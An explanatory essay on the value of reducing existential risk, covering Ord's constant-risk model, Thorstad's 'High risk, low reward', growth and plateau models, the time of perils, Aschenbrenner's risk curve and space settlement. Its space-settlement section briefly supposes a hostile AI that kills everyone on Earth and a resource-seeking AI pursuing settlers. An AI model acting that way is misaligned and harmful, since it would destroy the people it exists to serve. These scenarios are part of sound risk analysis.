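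All of this assumes that money reduces risk smoothly. *Existential risk*, a forum post responding to Ord's interview, points out that it may not. Funding might achieve little until researchers know enough to use it, or a lack of political support might mean that hiring more researchers would hardly help. The post illustrates the problem with a model in which money and labor permanently reduce the yearly risk. Doubling one of these inputs lengthens the expected future from 3.2 years to 4.2 when the risk starts at about 30% a year, but from about 1,300 years to about 256,000 when it starts below 0.1%.

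Those figures depend on the exponents in the formula that turns money and labor into safety. The post's results correspond to exponents of 0.5. One commenter suggested also trying 0.2, which makes returns diminish faster. With exponents of 0.2 and the second example's starting amounts of money and labor, the doubling lengthens the expected future by 11 years, from 18 to 29, instead of by a quarter of a million.

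## Thorstad's challenge, 2022 and 2023

Ord thought more realistic assumptions might make reducing existential risk more valuable than it looks in the constant-risk model. In a March 2022 working paper, Thorstad changed Ord's assumptions one at a time, checking after each change whether a pessimist who puts the risk at 20% per century could now defend the astronomical value thesis.

In August 2022 Thorstad posted a version of the paper on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people who want to do as much good as they can. The final version, *High risk, low reward*, came out in the journal *Philosophy and Public Affairs* in 2023. It adds models of faster growth and a discussion of philosophical consequences, and it is slightly more cautious. Thorstad called the time of perils hypothesis "probably false" in the 2022 abstract, but "questionable" in 2023. The hypothesis is that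 existential risk is high now but will soon fall to a very low level and stay there.

In the article, Thorstad argues that, across a range of assumptions, pessimism does not raise the value of reducing existential risk and often lowers it so much that it "threatens to falsify" the astronomical value thesis. This combines a claim about direction (more risk, less value) with a claim about size (at 20% risk, the value is not astronomical). One can be true without the other. If an action were worth a million centuries on optimistic assumptions and half a million on pessimistic ones, pessimism would lower its value, but the value would still be astronomical.

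Thorstad sets no numerical threshold for "astronomical", but an example in *High risk, low reward* indicates the scale. In the constant-risk model, removing a trillionth of this century's risk is worth a trillionth of a century. At 13 billion births per century, that is about a hundredth of a life, and Thorstad suggests that lifting several people out of poverty may be worth more. The view that even a minute reduction in existential risk outweighs almost any other good deed requires a far higher value.

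### Centuries that get better

The assumption that every century has the same value is an obvious one to change. Later centuries may have more people in them, living longer and better lives. Ord and Adamczewski had considered linear growth, in which this century is worth *v*, the next 2*v*, the one after that 3*v*, and so on. Thorstad added quadratic growth (*v*, 4*v*, 9*v*) and, in the 2023 appendix, cubic growth (*v*, 8*v*, 27*v*). If the risk is *r* in every century, removing a share *f* of this century's risk is now worth

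- *fv*/*r* with linear growth,
- *fv*(2 − *r*)/*r*² with quadratic growth,
- *fv*(*r*² − 6*r* + 6)/*r*³ with cubic growth.

To see where these formulas come from, suppose an action removes all of this century's risk. The same run of dangers then begins a century later, so humanity gains the century in which it would have been destroyed. If that was the tenth century from now, humanity will be destroyed in the eleventh instead. An action that removes only a tenth of the risk is worth a tenth as much.

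If all centuries are equally good, it makes no difference which one humanity gains, so the value of protection does not depend on the level of risk. If centuries improve, gaining a late one is much better. With a 20% risk per century, the catastrophe comes on average in the fifth century, so under linear growth a perfectly safe century now is worth 5*v*. With a 0.2% risk, it comes on average in the five-hundredth, and the same protection is worth 500*v*.

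The table gives the value of removing a tenth of this century's risk, measured in centuries as good as the present one.

| Growth in value | 20% risk | 2% risk | 0.2% risk | 0.02% risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Linear | 0.5 | 5 | 50 | 500 |
| Quadratic | 4.5 | 495 | 49,950 | 5 million |
| Cubic | 60.5 | 73,505 | 75 million | 75 billion |

Growth raises the value of protection for everyone, but far more for the optimist, because a pessimist expects humanity to die out before most of the growth has happened. The value of protection at a 0.2% risk per century is 100 times the value at 20% under linear growth, about 11,000 times under quadratic growth and over a million times under cubic growth. Harris describes this as a race between rising value and accumulating risk. Cutting the risk in every century to a hundredth lets humanity last about a hundred times as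 long, and the extra centuries are worth more the faster value grows. Under cubic growth, a century that comes a hundred times later is a million times as valuable.

The claim about direction therefore holds for any pattern of growth in which centuries keep improving, as long as the risk stays constant and the action affects only this century. (If centuries were getting steadily worse, it would be better to gain an early one, and pessimism would raise the value of protection.)

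The claim about size is less secure. Under cubic growth, removing a tenth of the risk is worth 60.5 centuries to the pessimist. That is nearly 800 billion lives at the present birth rate, and removing even a trillionth of the risk is worth about eight lives. But if 10¹⁶ future lives depended on getting through this century, removing a tenth of a 20% risk would be worth 200 trillion lives, about 250 times the 800 billion. Whether 60.5 centuries counts as astronomical depends on which comparison one makes.

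Thorstad also doubts that cubic growth is realistic. In the usual argument for it, which Thorstad takes from the philosopher Christian Tarsney, humanity spreads through space in all directions at a fixed speed and settles every habitable planet it reaches, so the volume of settled space grows with the cube of time. But demographers expect the population to shrink, and people would have to be very intent on expansion to keep spreading at that pace for many centuries.

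Growth in value would also have to start soon. Suppose value stays at its present level for 2,000 years and then grows cubically. At a 20% risk per century, humanity has about a 1% chance of lasting that long, and the value of removing a tenth of this century's risk falls from 60.5 centuries to 0.8. At a 0.2% risk per century, the same delay reduces the value by only 4%.

### Growth by a fixed percentage

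Exponential growth is more of a problem for the argument. Suppose each century is worth *a* times the one before, where *a* = 1.1 means growth of 10% per century. The chance of reaching each century is 1 − *r* times the chance of reaching the one before, so its expected value is *a*(1 − *r*) times as large. The expected value of the future is finite if this number is below one, because the contributions shrink from each century to the next, and infinite otherwise.

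At a risk of 20% per century, removing a tenth of this century's risk is worth about 0.2 centuries if value grows by 10% per century, 0.6 if it grows by 20%, and 3.1 if it grows by 24%. If value grows by 25% or more, the sum diverges and the model no longer gives a usable answer.

Growth of 25% per century is slow, only about 0.22% a year. The appendix to *High risk, low reward* describes its growth rates as annual, but the variable in the model is growth per century. Thorstad cites an estimate that income per person will grow by 2.1% a year this century, which would multiply it by about eight. If value grew at that rate forever, the future would have infinite expected value even with a 20% risk in every century.

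Thorstad replies that no economist expects such growth to last forever. Rapid economic growth has gone on for only a few centuries, after a vastly longer period without it. If world income per person, now about $12,000, kept growing at 2.1% a year, it would pass 10¹⁰⁰ dollars within 11,000 years. More money also doesn't mean proportionally more value. Thorstad doubts that Elon Musk, who is over a million times richer than he is, has a million times his well-being. Value might still grow exponentially if the population grew along with the economy, as it once did, but most economists think the two no longer grow together and may never do so again.

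These are strong reasons to reject endless growth, but they do not rule out a few centuries of very rapid growth that then levels off, which is all a pessimist needs.

### A quick rise to a high plateau

Some critics think the value of human civilization would probably develop this way. A technologically advanced civilization might expand very quickly, fill the space available to it, and then stay close to a ceiling. Humanity now uses a tiny fraction of the sun's energy, so if value rises with the energy people can use, a century at the ceiling might be worth a billion times as much as this one. On that view, counting the benefits of survival in centuries like our own is misleading, because the century gained would probably be far better.

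Value might instead reach a more modest plateau, with the first three centuries, including this one, each worth *v* and every later century worth a million *v*. At a risk of 20% per century, humanity has a 51% chance (0.8³) of surviving to the plateau. If the catastrophe strikes there, the century that humanity gains is worth a million *v*. Removing all of this century's risk is therefore worth about 512,000 centuries like the present one, and removing a tenth of it is worth about 51,200.

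| Centuries before the plateau | Removing a tenth of a 20% risk | Removing a tenth of a 0.2% risk |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 51,200 | 99,400 |
| 20 | 1,150 | 96,100 |
| 50 | 1.5 | 90,500 |

With an early plateau, pessimism cuts the value of protection only about in half, and the remaining value is enormous. The level of risk matters only because it affects the chance of reaching the plateau. After that, every century is equally good, and high risk does not lower the value of protection any further, just as in Ord's original model. If the plateau is fifty centuries away, pessimism implies almost no chance of reaching it, and Thorstad's conclusion holds in full.

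Thorstad conceded that constant value was a bad assumption and that the growth models had not explicitly covered a plateau. Thorstad replied that a very valuable future may still matter little if humanity is unlikely enough to reach it, and that work on present problems may also have large long-term benefits. The point about probability works well against a distant plateau, but not against one that humanity has an even chance of reaching.

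Later modelling has strengthened the objection. Arvo Muñoz Morán extended the model to include logistic growth, in which value rises along an S-shaped curve towards a ceiling. Only cubic and logistic growth gave mitigation astronomical value, according to *Rethink's CURVE Sequence*, a review of reports by the research organization Rethink Priorities.

The height of the plateau remains very uncertain. Thorstad's remark about Musk applies here too, because a civilization with a billion times as much energy need not contain a billion times as much well-being. To have that much well-being, it would probably need vastly more people, or other beings whose lives matter. Someone who expects the population to settle near ten billion, in moderately better conditions than today, should expect a low plateau and can reasonably use one present century as the unit of value.

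### Protection that lasts

Ord's model also assumes that protection ends with the century. Thorstad accepts that people might found international institutions that reduce risk for several centuries, but this makes only a modest difference if the value of each century stays constant. Removing all risk for *N* centuries postpones all later risk by *N* centuries, so it adds the value of *N* centuries. For mitigation to be astronomically valuable, people alive today would have to control the risk in very distant centuries. Thorstad asks whether anyone can expect institutions founded now, or their successors, to exist millions of years from now.

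Suppose, however, that an action could reduce the risk by a share *f* in every century forever. The expected value of the future in Ord's model is *v*/*r* − *v*. A permanent cut replaces *r* with (1 − *f*)*r*, so the gain is

*v*/((1 − *f*)*r*) − *v*/*r* = (*f*/(1 − *f*)) × (*v*/*r*).

If the starting risk is 20%, a permanent 10% cut, to 18%, is worth five-ninths of a century. That is less than six times the value of the same cut for this century alone, because an 18% risk still leaves humanity little time to benefit. A permanent 50% cut is worth five centuries, and a permanent 90% cut is worth 45. Each of these figures would be a hundred times as large if the starting risk were 0.2%, so pessimism about risk again lowers the value of reducing it.

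This comparison assumes that pessimists and optimists remove the same share of the risk. Harris's summary also includes a comparison in which people permanently reduce the risk to a particular level. Reducing it to 0.1% per century adds 995 centuries to humanity's expected future if the risk was 20%, and 950 if it was 2%. The pessimist gains slightly more, but has to eliminate 99.5% of the risk to reach 0.1%, compared with 95% for the optimist.

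The value of a permanent cut grows without bound as *f* approaches 100%, and ending all existential risk forever would have infinite value in the model. Thorstad knows of no proposed action that could do this. A footnote gives other reasons for caution about infinite value. Humanity can reach only a finite region of space, decision theorists have not agreed on how to handle infinities, and tiny chances of immense rewards could govern every decision, a problem known as fanaticism.

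Thorstad examines growth and lasting protection separately, although a pessimist might reasonably expect both. At a starting risk of 20%, a permanent 10% cut combined with quadratic growth is worth 76 centuries, compared with 4.5 for growth alone and 0.6 for lasting protection alone. A permanent 90% cut combined with quadratic growth is worth about 242,000 centuries. The pessimist can reach very large values without a plateau or cubic growth, but must assume that an action taken today will hold down nearly all existential risk for a very long time. About two-thirds of the value that remains after the 90% cut lies more than 10,000 years in the future.

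Thorstad concludes that the pessimist's best hope is the time of perils hypothesis. On this hypothesis, existential risk falls mostly because humanity has passed through a dangerous period, so a single action doesn't have to keep it low forever.

### What would follow for ethics

The 2023 article draws several philosophical conclusions, all of which depend on the risk staying high. One concerns consequentialism, the view that people ought to do whatever has the best results. Critics have long complained that it demands too much, since it seems to require people with savings to give much of them to the poor. Some philosophers now think that the size of humanity's future makes its demands even heavier. If existential risk is high, people today should apparently devote their wealth to reducing it, and if it is low, they should invest for later generations. Either way, they might have to neglect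 poverty and injustice in their own time.

According to Thorstad, a high and lasting risk weakens both demands, because reducing the risk is worth less and savings are less likely to reach anyone. It may then be better for consequentialists to spend their resources on people alive today. This is only a partial relief, because the original demand to help the poor remains. A consequentialist who thinks the risk is low gets no relief, and by Thorstad's reasoning has more reason than before to make sacrifices for the distant future.

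The article also challenges longtermism. Thorstad uses a strong definition from Greaves and MacAskill, on which the best options in today's most important decisions are also nearly the best for the far future, and do much more good there than in the near future. Reducing existential risk is one of longtermists' main examples of such an option. A pessimist who rejects the time of perils hypothesis may have to give up that example in many cases. Other projects for improving the far future would also lose value, because that future would probably be short.

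Thorstad connects this with a more general dilemma. Longtermists who are optimistic about the future have trouble finding practical ways to improve it, while those who are pessimistic have less reason to preserve it. The growth models support only the claim about pessimists. Low risk may leave less for people to do, but in most of these models it makes reducing the remaining risk by a given share much more valuable.

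Some opponents of longtermism have defended pure time preference, which gives future welfare less weight simply because it comes later. Thorstad points out that a high, persistent risk would let them argue against longtermism without it, because the risk itself would heavily discount the far future. Such a risk would not justify paying little attention to one's grandchildren, since a 20% risk per century reduces the expected value of a benefit a hundred years away by only a fifth.

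### What Thorstad wants people to do differently

In the blog version of *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad suggests that many people have been making arguments that support their opponents' side. Ord made much the same point in 2020 about people who stress the danger and people who play it down, but he was far more willing than Thorstad to assume that the danger would end early.

*Vanderbilt philosopher says optimism about existential risk is central to reducing it*, a news report from Thorstad's employer, Vanderbilt University, describes more practical recommendations. Thorstad calls for "an avoidance of panic and exaggeration" and suggests that some of the philanthropic money now going to existential risk might do more good in traditional causes such as global health. Thorstad also thinks that pessimistic warnings about AI may undercut the case for prioritizing its existential risks, and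 that present harms such as bias and privacy violations may matter more. The models alone cannot establish these priorities, because they estimate the value of survival but not what a donation to existential risk reduction or global health would achieve.

Thorstad disputes both the claim that work on existential risk is so valuable that other causes can hardly compete and the idea that a greater danger makes this claim easier to defend. Thorstad does not claim that the work is a waste of money, and first concedes in the 2023 article that it may be "quite valuable" at present levels of spending.

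## When danger is temporary

The constant-risk model assumes the same risk for this century and every later one. Someone who agrees with Ord that the present is unusually dangerous needs one number for this century and another for later ones, and using two numbers changes the result considerably.

Let *r*₁ be the risk this century, and let *F*, as before, be the value of surviving it. The world as it stands is then worth (1 − *r*₁)*F*. Suppose an action removes a share *f* of this century's risk and has no effect on later centuries. The chance of surviving this century rises to 1 − (1 − *f*)*r*₁, while *F* stays the same. The value of the action is the difference:

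V[X] = [1 − (1 − *f*)*r*₁]*F* − (1 − *r*₁)*F* = *f* × *r*₁ × *F*.

This derivation requires no assumptions about what later centuries are like. The risk may rise, fall or fluctuate, and the centuries may get better or worse, because *F* includes all of that. Ord's model and Thorstad's growth models are special cases.

The formula also shows when pessimism lowers the value of protection. If someone doubles their estimate of this century's risk, the value they place on a given relative cut falls only if their estimate of *F* falls by more than half. In the constant-risk model, *F* is *v*/*r*, which halves exactly when *r* doubles, so the value doesn't change. In the growth models, *F* falls by more than half, so the value drops.

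If every century is worth *v* and the risk after this century is a constant *r*₂, then *F* = *v*/*r*₂ and

V[X] = *fv* × *r*₁/*r*₂.

The table works out the four combinations of high and low risk.

| Risk this century | Risk in each later century | Value of survival (*F*) | Removing a tenth of this century's risk | Removing 0.1 percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20% | 5*v* | 0.1*v* (10 years) | 0.005*v* (6 months) |
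| 20% | 0.1% | 1,000*v* | 20*v* (2,000 years) | 1*v* (100 years) |
| 0.1% | 20% | 5*v* | 0.0005*v* (18 days) | 0.005*v* (6 months) |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 1,000*v* | 0.1*v* (10 years) | 1*v* (100 years) |

Pessimism about the present multiplies the value of the relative cut by 200, and pessimism about the future divides it by 200, so someone equally pessimistic about both gives it the same value as an optimist does. If the cut is measured in percentage points, only the later risk affects its value.

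### Which centuries the pessimist is pessimistic about

Readers of the version Thorstad posted on the Effective Altruism Forum complained that the word "pessimism" conflated these two attitudes. The post defined pessimism as a view about per-century risk, but the estimates it quoted stop at about 2100. One reader doubted that the people who made them expected anything like 20% risk in each later century. Another noted that Ord, in *The Precipice*, gives humanity an even chance of never suffering an existential catastrophe. Combined with a one-in-six risk this century, that implies a 60% chance of lasting safety if humanity survives the century, whereas a constant risk would make that chance zero.

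Thorstad accepted the complaint and called the wording somewhat misleading. A first draft had defined pessimism as a view about this century alone, which forced Thorstad to keep repeating the assumption of constant risk. The repetition made the paper clumsy and gave away its ending, and readers had complained about that too. Thorstad could not think of a wording that would satisfy everyone, but suggested that one lesson of the paper was that pessimists should probably believe the danger is temporary.

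The 2023 article defines pessimism in terms of this century's risk alone. Pessimism in this sense lowers the value of protection only if we also assume that the danger will last.

### A model of the dangerous period

The astronomer Carl Sagan named the time of perils. He imagined many civilizations discovering science, quickly gaining the means to destroy themselves, and then either learning to limit those means or dying out. Rethink Priorities' *Charting the precipice* describes the time of perils hypothesis as important among people concerned with existential risk.

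In *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad turns it into a model with three quantities. The risk is *r* in each of the next *N* centuries, counting this one, and *r*₂ in every century after that. Let *S* be the value of a future that begins in safety, which is *v*(1 − *r*₂)/*r*₂ by Ord's formula. Removing a share *f* of this century's risk is then worth

V[X] = *fv*[1 − (1 − *r*)ᴺ] + *fr*(1 − *r*)ᴺ⁻¹*S*.

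The term before the plus sign is the value gained during the dangerous period, and it cannot exceed *fv*. In the favorable cases, nearly all the value comes from the term after the plus sign. In that term, *fr* is the increase in the chance of surviving this century, (1 − *r*)ᴺ⁻¹ is the chance of then surviving the remaining dangerous centuries, and *S* is the value of the future after them.

The next table shows the value of removing a tenth of this century's risk when *r* is 20%, measured in centuries like the present one. The figures are Thorstad's, except those in the single-century column, which follow from the same formula.

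| Risk after the dangerous period | 1 century of danger | 2 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.0 | 1.6 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 20 | 16 | 8.3 | 2.8 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.01% | 200 | 160 | 82 | 26.9 | 3.0 | 0.1 |

Thorstad draws two conditions from this: the dangerous period must be short, and the risk afterwards must be very low. If both hold, Thorstad agrees that reducing existential risk may have astronomical value, especially if later centuries are also better than this one. With two centuries of danger and a later risk of 0.01%, the action in the table is worth 160 centuries, or about two trillion lives at the present birth rate. Removing a trillionth of this century's risk would be worth about 21 lives, compared with a hundredth of a life in the constant-risk model.

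A lower later risk can partly make up for a longer dangerous period, and vice versa. Each extra dangerous century multiplies the main term by 0.8, so ten extra centuries reduce it about as much as a tenfold increase in the later risk. But as the dangerous period lengthens, the later risk soon has to be extremely low. If the period lasted fifty centuries, the later risk would have to be about one in 45 million per century for the action to be worth 16 centuries.

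The bottom row of the table is also stricter than it may seem. Ord puts the risk from natural hazards at about one in 10,000 per century, or 0.01%. Reaching that row would therefore mean removing almost all the risk that people create, or reducing the natural risk as well.

The risk must also stay low. If it fell to 0.1% but returned to 20% for one century in every fifty, humanity could expect to last about 200 centuries after the first dangerous period, compared with 999 if the risk stayed at 0.1%. Muñoz Morán's *The Value of Existential Risk Mitigation* extends the model to more varied patterns than one high level of risk followed by one low level.

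### When more danger stops raising the value

Thorstad's table holds the risk during the dangerous period at 20%, so it doesn't show what happens when that risk changes. An increase in *r* has opposite effects on the main term. It leaves more of this century's danger to remove, but it also makes humanity less likely to get through the other dangerous centuries. The derivative of *r*(1 − *r*)ᴺ⁻¹ is

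(1 − *r*)ᴺ⁻²(1 − *Nr*),

which is positive as long as *r* is below 1/*N*. The main term therefore rises with the risk until *r* = 1/*N*, and then falls.

The quantity *r*(1 − *r*)ᴺ⁻¹ is the probability that a catastrophe is due this century and none in the rest of the dangerous period. In that case, averting this one catastrophe brings humanity to safety. This is most likely when the expected number of catastrophes over the whole period is one. If the risk is lower, there is probably no catastrophe to avert this century, and if it is higher, averting one now probably only delays catastrophe until later in the period.

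| Length of the dangerous period | 1% risk | 5% risk | 10% risk | 20% risk | 50% risk | Main term peaks at |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 century | 1.0 | 5.0 | 10 | 20 | 50 | 100% |
| 2 centuries | 1.0 | 4.8 | 9.0 | 16 | 25 | 50% |
| 5 centuries | 1.0 | 4.1 | 6.6 | 8.3 | 3.2 | 20% |
| 10 centuries | 0.9 | 3.2 | 3.9 | 2.8 | 0.2 | 10% |
| 50 centuries | 0.65 | 0.50 | 0.16 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 2% |

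These are again the values of removing a tenth of this century's risk, measured in present centuries, but with a later risk of 0.1%. The critical length is five centuries at the working figure of 20%, and six at Ord's one in six. If the danger will end sooner than that, a somewhat higher estimate of the risk is a reason to do more, as common sense suggests, but if it will last longer, Thorstad's paradox returns. The forum post's advice was that optimists about current risk should find reducing it even more important than pessimists do. A reader used this derivative to show that the advice fails for short dangerous periods.

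The turning point exists only because all the dangerous centuries in the model are equally dangerous. If only this century became riskier, the value of the cut would keep rising, as the general formula implies.

The value of a fixed percentage-point cut has no such turning point. It depends on *F*, which can only fall as risk in the remaining dangerous centuries rises. The fall is small if the dangerous period is short. With two dangerous centuries and a later risk of 0.1%, removing one percentage point is worth 9.9 centuries if *r* is 1%, and 8.0 if *r* is 20%. With ten dangerous centuries, the figures are 9.2 and 1.4. Pessimists still have more percentage points to remove, and may find each one easier to remove.

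Protection that lasts until the danger is over is worth much more than protection for a single century. Cutting a 20% risk by a tenth in each of ten dangerous centuries would gain about 30 centuries, compared with 2.8 for a cut in this century only. A treaty or an institution would have to survive for a thousand years to provide this protection, which is a lot to expect, but far less than the millions of years the constant-risk model seemed to require.

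### Whether wisdom will catch up with technology

All of this leaves open whether the risk will fall. Pessimists believe that the risk is high because people have invented very destructive technologies. Thorstad argues that future technologies will probably be more powerful still, so the same reasoning suggests that the risk will rise. Anyone who expects it to fall needs to name something that will reduce the risk faster than new technology increases it. Thorstad examines growing wisdom, growing wealth and the settlement of space, and sets aside the idea that advanced AI could end the dangerous period.

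Sagan thought the underlying problem was that people's power had grown faster than their wisdom. Ord develops this idea by treating humanity as a single, very young agent that may acquire "civilizational virtues" such as prudence, patience and unity. Thorstad objects that neither of them explains why these virtues would grow quickly, or how they could reduce the risk by a factor of hundreds or thousands. For example, a country with 5% of the world's people already has a reason to care about 5% of the victims, so unity under a world state would multiply its concern by at most twenty, and Thorstad thinks the pessimist needs far more. (Thorstad says that many countries are this large. Only India and China are, though the United States is not far below.) Voters may also reject a government that is much more patient than they are.

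Thorstad tests the virtues one at a time, but their effects could multiply. A twentyfold improvement from unity and a tenfold improvement from patience would together cut a 20% risk to 0.1%, if safety increased in proportion to concern. Thorstad allows that a combination might be enough, but says nobody has worked out the argument in detail.

A better reply offers a mechanism that doesn't depend on virtue. Some critics point out that engineers routinely make failures thousands of times less likely, and have built extremely reliable aircraft and computers without first improving human character. Cheap detection of new pathogens, better physical barriers and routine sterilization might do the same for engineered pandemics. But engineers made aircraft safe partly by studying crashes, and nobody will be able to study an extinction. Safety engineering also works better against accidents than against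 people trying to defeat it.

### Whether rich societies will buy safety

The most developed argument comes from economics. Some economists believe that pollution follows an environmental Kuznets curve, rising as a poor country industrializes and falling once it is rich enough to care more about clean air than about extra goods. Aschenbrenner proposed in 2020 that existential risk follows a similar curve. People today may have technologies that could destroy them but not yet be rich enough to spend much on safety. As they get richer, they value extra consumption less and their lives more, so they shift workers and research towards safety. Aschenbrenner also warned that if the risk grows quickly with the size of the economy and safety research soon runs into diminishing returns, perhaps no policy could prevent an eventual catastrophe.

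Thorstad calls this one of the best arguments for the time of perils, but has three objections. In Aschenbrenner's model, consumption causes the risk, whereas pessimists mostly fear new technology. Safety research can also be dangerous. A technology for pushing asteroids away from Earth could also push them towards it, which is why Ord and other leading pessimists think that developing it would be a bad idea. Lastly, the result assumes that society divides its resources in the best possible way, but countries have an incentive to leave the work to others, because each bears the full cost of its own safety measures and receives only part of the benefit.

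Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, rebuilt the model partly in response. They agree with Thorstad that people had mostly asserted the time of perils without a strong defense. In the new version, technology itself drives the risk. If *A* is the level of technology and *x* is the share of possible consumption that society allows itself, the risk per unit of time is proportional to

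*A*ᵅ*x*ᵝ.

Better technology raises the risk at any given *x*, and society can lower the risk by reducing *x*, either by banning dangerous methods or by spending on protection. While people are poor, the best policy is to sacrifice no consumption, and the risk grows along with technology. Later it becomes worthwhile to give up more and more consumption, and the risk falls even though technology keeps advancing.

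Whether the risk falls far enough depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its benefit as people get richer. This rate is γ, the same quantity as η in Ramsey's formula. If γ is above one, there is a limit to how good consumption can make life. Richer people then gain little from more goods but could still lose their whole future, so they keep spending on safety, and humanity has some chance of surviving indefinitely. If γ is one or less, the benefits of consumption grow without limit, people keep accepting too much risk in order to consume more, and a catastrophe eventually becomes certain. Economists commonly estimate γ at more than one.

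In a simulation with γ at 1.5, the risk is about 0.1% a year today, peaks roughly 25 years from now and then declines. Humanity has a 65% chance of never suffering a man-made catastrophe. Trammell and Aschenbrenner chose some of the settings to put the peak near that date and make the chart easy to read, so the simulation illustrates how risk could fall but is not evidence that the dangerous period will be short.

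It also reveals a limitation of Thorstad's model, in which the later risk is constant, so a catastrophe is certain eventually, however low that risk is. With the simulation's settings, the risk keeps falling, though eventually by only about a third per century. If the risk were 20% this century and fell by a third every century from now on, it would take about 19 centuries to reach 0.01%, yet humanity would have a 53% chance of never suffering a catastrophe. A slow decline can therefore give the pessimist what Thorstad's two conditions were meant to secure, as long as it continues.

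The revised model resolves the objection about consumption, but the worry about dangerous safety research remains in a different form. The model assumes that β is greater than α, meaning that a society could always reduce its risk by spending all the gains from new technology on safety rather than consumption. If asteroid deflection is typical of safety research, that assumption may be false, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that a catastrophe would then be unavoidable unless consumption fell towards zero.

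Trammell and Aschenbrenner only partly answer the objection about policy. The curve appears at any ordinary discount rate, so the planner in the model doesn't have to care about the distant future. Short-sighted voters alone would therefore not defeat the argument, but rivalry between countries might. Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge that severe and lasting policy failures could overturn their conclusions about growth and risk, and they cite Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley, who argue that governments now spend far too little on preventing catastrophes even by conventional standards.

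Trammell and Aschenbrenner's 2025 version of *Existential Risk and Growth* places more weight on a second route to safety, in which new technology solves problems that existing technology has created. If dangerous technologies already exist, halting technological growth is also dangerous. They conclude that the growth rate that minimizes total risk is typically above zero and may well be high.

### Whether distance will protect anyone

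Sagan also believed that every surviving civilization would have to settle space, since a single disaster can destroy a species that lives on one planet. Thorstad replies that settlement would mainly protect against natural disasters such as asteroid impacts, and on Ord's figures natural disasters are a tiny part of the danger. An engineered disease or a hostile AI that had killed everyone on Earth could probably reach Mars. Settlements light years apart would be harder to reach, but Thorstad expects them to take many millennia to establish, which is far too long to help the pessimist.

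Rendall (2024), in *Space settlement and the time of perils*, answers that humanity could have a long future even if most settlements remained vulnerable, because a few survivors would be enough. Some groups would leave Earth for religious or moral reasons, or to escape such dangers, and might cut off communication with everyone else. War across great distances would be slow, and there would be little to fight about. In the comments, Rendall suggests that as few as ten settlements within the solar system might offer real protection, so humanity would not have to wait for interstellar travel.

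How much protection space settlements would offer depends on whether disasters strike them independently. If each of ten settlements faced an independent 20% risk per century, the chance of losing all ten in the same century would be about one in ten million. But if one percentage point of that risk came from dangers that could reach every settlement, the chance of losing them all would be about 1%, and a later risk of 1% per century is too high for protection today to be very valuable. Commenters on *Space settlement and the time of perils* argued that AI is such a danger. A present-day spacecraft can reach Pluto in about ten years, and a colony there would depend on fragile machinery to survive. Rendall thinks an AI would need strange motives to pursue isolated settlers across the solar system, though one commenter replied that an AI seeking all available resources would have a motive.

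Spreading further could even increase the danger. JordanStone (2025), in *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future*, argues that some conceivable disasters could destroy a civilization spanning the whole galaxy. Examples are self-replicating machines and vacuum decay, a hypothetical change in the state of empty space that would spread outwards and destroy everything it reached. If many independent civilizations could each cause such a disaster, one of them almost inevitably would, unless some system of government could restrain them all. JordanStone (2026) returned to the problem in *What to do in a vulnerable universe* because the earlier post had left the solutions very open.

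One comment on *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future* suggests that the risk of complete extinction might fall to zero for good if probes were already leaving in many directions at close to the speed of light, because a disaster that started behind them might never catch them all. Most of the future's value could still be lost.

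## Replies from uncertainty about future risk

Nobody knows whether wisdom, wealth or space settlement will ever reduce existential risk. From 2022 on, several critics used this uncertainty to reply to Thorstad. They argued that if there is a reasonable chance that long-run risk is tiny, humanity's expected future is very long, because scenarios in which humanity survives for millions of years dominate the average. Protecting that future should then be very valuable. The critics are right about the length of the expected future, but their conclusion about the value of protecting it needs a further condition, which some versions of the reply leave out.

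### Averaging chances of survival instead of rates

The mathematics comes from a paper about interest rates, Weitzman's *Why the Far-Distant Future Should Be Discounted at Its Lowest Possible Rate* (1998). It begins with a common complaint that steady discounting makes a disaster 400 years away matter much less than one 300 years away, although almost nobody feels that way about events so distant. Weitzman answered that nobody knows what the right rate will be, so an analyst with several candidate rates should work out what a future dollar is worth today under each and average the results. Averaging the rates first gives the wrong answer.

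The same goes for extinction. Suppose someone finds Stern's rate of 0.1% a year and Ng's rate of 0.01% equally credible. At the average rate, 0.055%, humanity would have a 0.4% chance of lasting 10,000 years. But this person thinks there is a 50% chance that Ng's rate is correct, in which case humanity's chance is 37%, so the overall chance must be at least 18%.

| Years ahead | Chance of survival at 0.1% a year | At 0.01% a year | Average chance | Constant yearly risk that gives the same chance |
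|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90% | 99% | 95% | 0.054% |
| 1,000 | 37% | 90% | 64% | 0.045% |
| 10,000 | 1 in 22,000 | 37% | 18% | 0.017% |
| 100,000 | practically zero | 1 in 22,000 | 1 in 44,000 | 0.011% |

After a few thousand years, Stern's rate contributes almost nothing to the average. Weitzman proved that the effective rate always moves towards the lowest candidate rate as one looks further ahead, even if that rate is unlikely. If the lowest rate has a credence of 1%, the distant future counts for a hundredth of what it would if that rate were certain. But that reduction applies only once, whereas a high rate reduces the future's value again every year.

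Economists disagreed about whether to treat interest rates this way. Gollier pointed out in 2004 that averaging a project's value at its end date, instead of its value today, makes the effective rate rise towards the highest candidate. According to a passage quoted in the comments on the forum post *The discount rate is not zero*, there is nevertheless a widespread consensus that something like Weitzman's conclusion is correct. The puzzle doesn't arise for extinction, because the chance that people will be alive in a given year is the average of the chances under each hypothesis, weighted by credence.

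The post argued that old threats linger while new ones keep arriving, and estimated that humanity could expect to last another 8,200 years. Carl Shulman disagreed in a comment, which another reader later copied under Thorstad's post. Shulman thinks the rate of extinction will quite likely approach zero within a few centuries if civilization survives. For example, cheap local production would let industry regrow after a disruption, and AI systems could enforce treaties against weapons of mass destruction for billions of years. The world might also pass through unstable arrangements until it happened on one that lasted. Shulman puts the chance of reaching such a stable state above 50%, and objects that a short expected future requires more than 99% confidence that humanity will never reach one.

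### What survivors should believe

A reader of Thorstad's post reached a similar conclusion by considering survival. The risk in the eightieth century from now matters only if humanity survives the 79 centuries before it. If humanity does survive that long, the risk per century was probably below 10% all along, because surviving a 10% risk 79 times in a row is very unlikely.

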